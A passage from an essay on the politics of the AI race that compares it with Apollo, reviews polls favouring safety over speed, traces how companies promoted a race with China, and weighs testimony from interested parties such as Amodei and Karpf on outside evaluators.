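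On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families and a pair of mules to a field near the launch site. He said that a fifth of Americans lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, met him there and said that NASA would cancel the launch if doing so would solve poverty. Paine thought space technology was child's play compared with the problems that concerned Abernathy. He gave some of the families places to watch the launch.

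Paine was right that stopping one rocket the day before its launch would not have fed anyone, because nearly all the money had already been spent. But that does not explain why the country could organise itself to reach the Moon but not to end hunger, which was Abernathy's question. A country can pursue several large goals together if its leaders want to. Apollo did not stop all social progress, and Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for health care for old and poor people, in 1965, when space spending was close to its peak.

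Apollo was less popular than people now remember. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, found in *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (2003) that throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Even just after the Moon landing, when support was unusually high, only 53% said it had been worth the cost. Apollo therefore shows that a democracy can finish a race without steady public enthusiasm. The people who objected at the time may still have been right about what the country gave up, despite the programme's later fame.

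Apollo was also easier to justify to those people than the AI race is. It had a clear finish line and a deadline. Congress voted on its budget every year, taxpayers across the country shared the cost, and the astronauts who took the greatest risks had volunteered. The four biggest American spenders planned to put the equivalent of about 2% of national output into AI in 2026, compared with about 0.7% for NASA in 1966. That money is private, so Congress did not vote on it, but public decisions about permits, power lines and tax breaks help determine who bears the side effects.

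Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, is more hopeful. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a rivalry into a system of shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, more than two years before the Moon landing. They agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon. But those limits did not take away either country's chance of reaching the Moon first, whereas a limit on frontier AI might decide who leads.

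### What the public says it wants

Americans have mostly told pollsters that they would accept slower AI in exchange for safety. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules and 9% chose speed. The project, a think tank funded by Eric Schmidt, urges the United States to outcompete China, so a bias towards its own position would not explain the result.

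The question did not mention China, and it combined AI safety with data security, which people may care about for other reasons. Someone could choose the rules and still change their mind if they thought China would take the lead. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults on superintelligence found that only about 5% supported fast development with little regulation. Its respondents also gave opinions without having to bear the consequences.

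The industry lost nearly all of the local votes on data centres in November 2026. Those votes had consequences, and they are good evidence of what people want in their own communities, but weak evidence of what they want for the country. A resident might vote against a nearby data centre and hope that another town accepts it. If every town voted that way, the country could end up with fewer data centres than most of its citizens wanted.

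People who bear a policy's costs may also judge it differently from people who only hear about it. Walzer cites a 1941 British poll about bombing Germany in reprisal for its air raids. About three-quarters of people supported this in some rural areas that had barely been bombed, but only 45% did in central London, where the raids were worst. A national majority for racing would be more convincing if it included the people who live near the turbines.

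Surveys and local votes do not settle whether a government may impose these costs, because elected governments sometimes have to act against public opinion and voters can be wrong about an unfamiliar technology. But a government that claims to act for the public should at least explain why it disagrees with such large majorities, and it should do this before it imposes the costs, while people can still object.

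### Who promoted the race?

Companies with a stake in the outcome helped persuade Washington that there was a race. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces this history. Its main finding, according to a companion article in Transformer, is that the technology industry used the story of a race with China to promote a broad set of policies, including military contracts, export controls and weaker regulation.

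In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and warning that it would help China lead in AI. In its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every policy it wanted to beating China.

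Companies have used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should win by keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says the country should win by sharing American technology with the world. Each policy suits the company that recommends it, though at most one can be the better way to win.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that people with industry motives have used the arms-race idea more than anyone else since the mid-2010s, mainly to resist regulation. A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, accuses the government and technology companies of using fear of China to win over a public that dislikes data centre construction. "Dishonest" is too broad, because some advocates plainly believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges, and national security officials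 had their own reasons to watch China after it published its AI plan in 2017.

Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's restrictions on chips. A campaign group that warns about data centres may raise more money when people fear them. Listening only to people with no stake in AI policy would exclude most of those who know much about it.

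### Should executives set the pace?

The same concern applies to companies that want to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals would all help Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

Karpf's most useful objection concerns the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI industry's own investors paid them as well as it pays its engineers, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. If they earned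 a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, many would soon apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

A public agency could reduce this problem by paying evaluators from a compulsory levy on the industry and making them wait before they joined a company they had inspected. It would still have trouble matching the industry's salaries. Amodei's outline for a law, published two months after Karpf's article, answers part of the objection because it would make the rules mandatory, but it doesn't answer Karpf's concern about companies designing the rules that will govern them.

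None of this shows that a speaker with a stake in the outcome is wrong. A drug company profits when doctors prescribe its medicine, but the medicine may still work. The refugee physicists who warned Roosevelt about a German bomb wanted him to fund research in their own field, but their fear was reasonable. It would be equally careless to reject the race because Altman benefits from it or to accept it because he is an expert.

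A speaker's interest in the outcome changes how much their statement adds to the evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed law would seriously damage the American lead, and a company that would have to pay for the law warns that it would. If the company had a 90% chance of giving this warning if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, the official should raise the estimate only to about 33%. The same warning from an independent engineer, with an 80% chance of giving it if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, should raise the estimate from 30% to about 63%. The company's warning is still evidence that the law would do the damage, though very weak evidence.

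The official can learn more from the company by asking for facts that someone else can check, such as how many days a test takes and how much computing power it uses. The company's engineers may know these facts better than anyone in government. But knowing how to build the model gives them no special right to decide whether a lower risk to the public is worth a week's delay on behalf of the people who would bear that risk.
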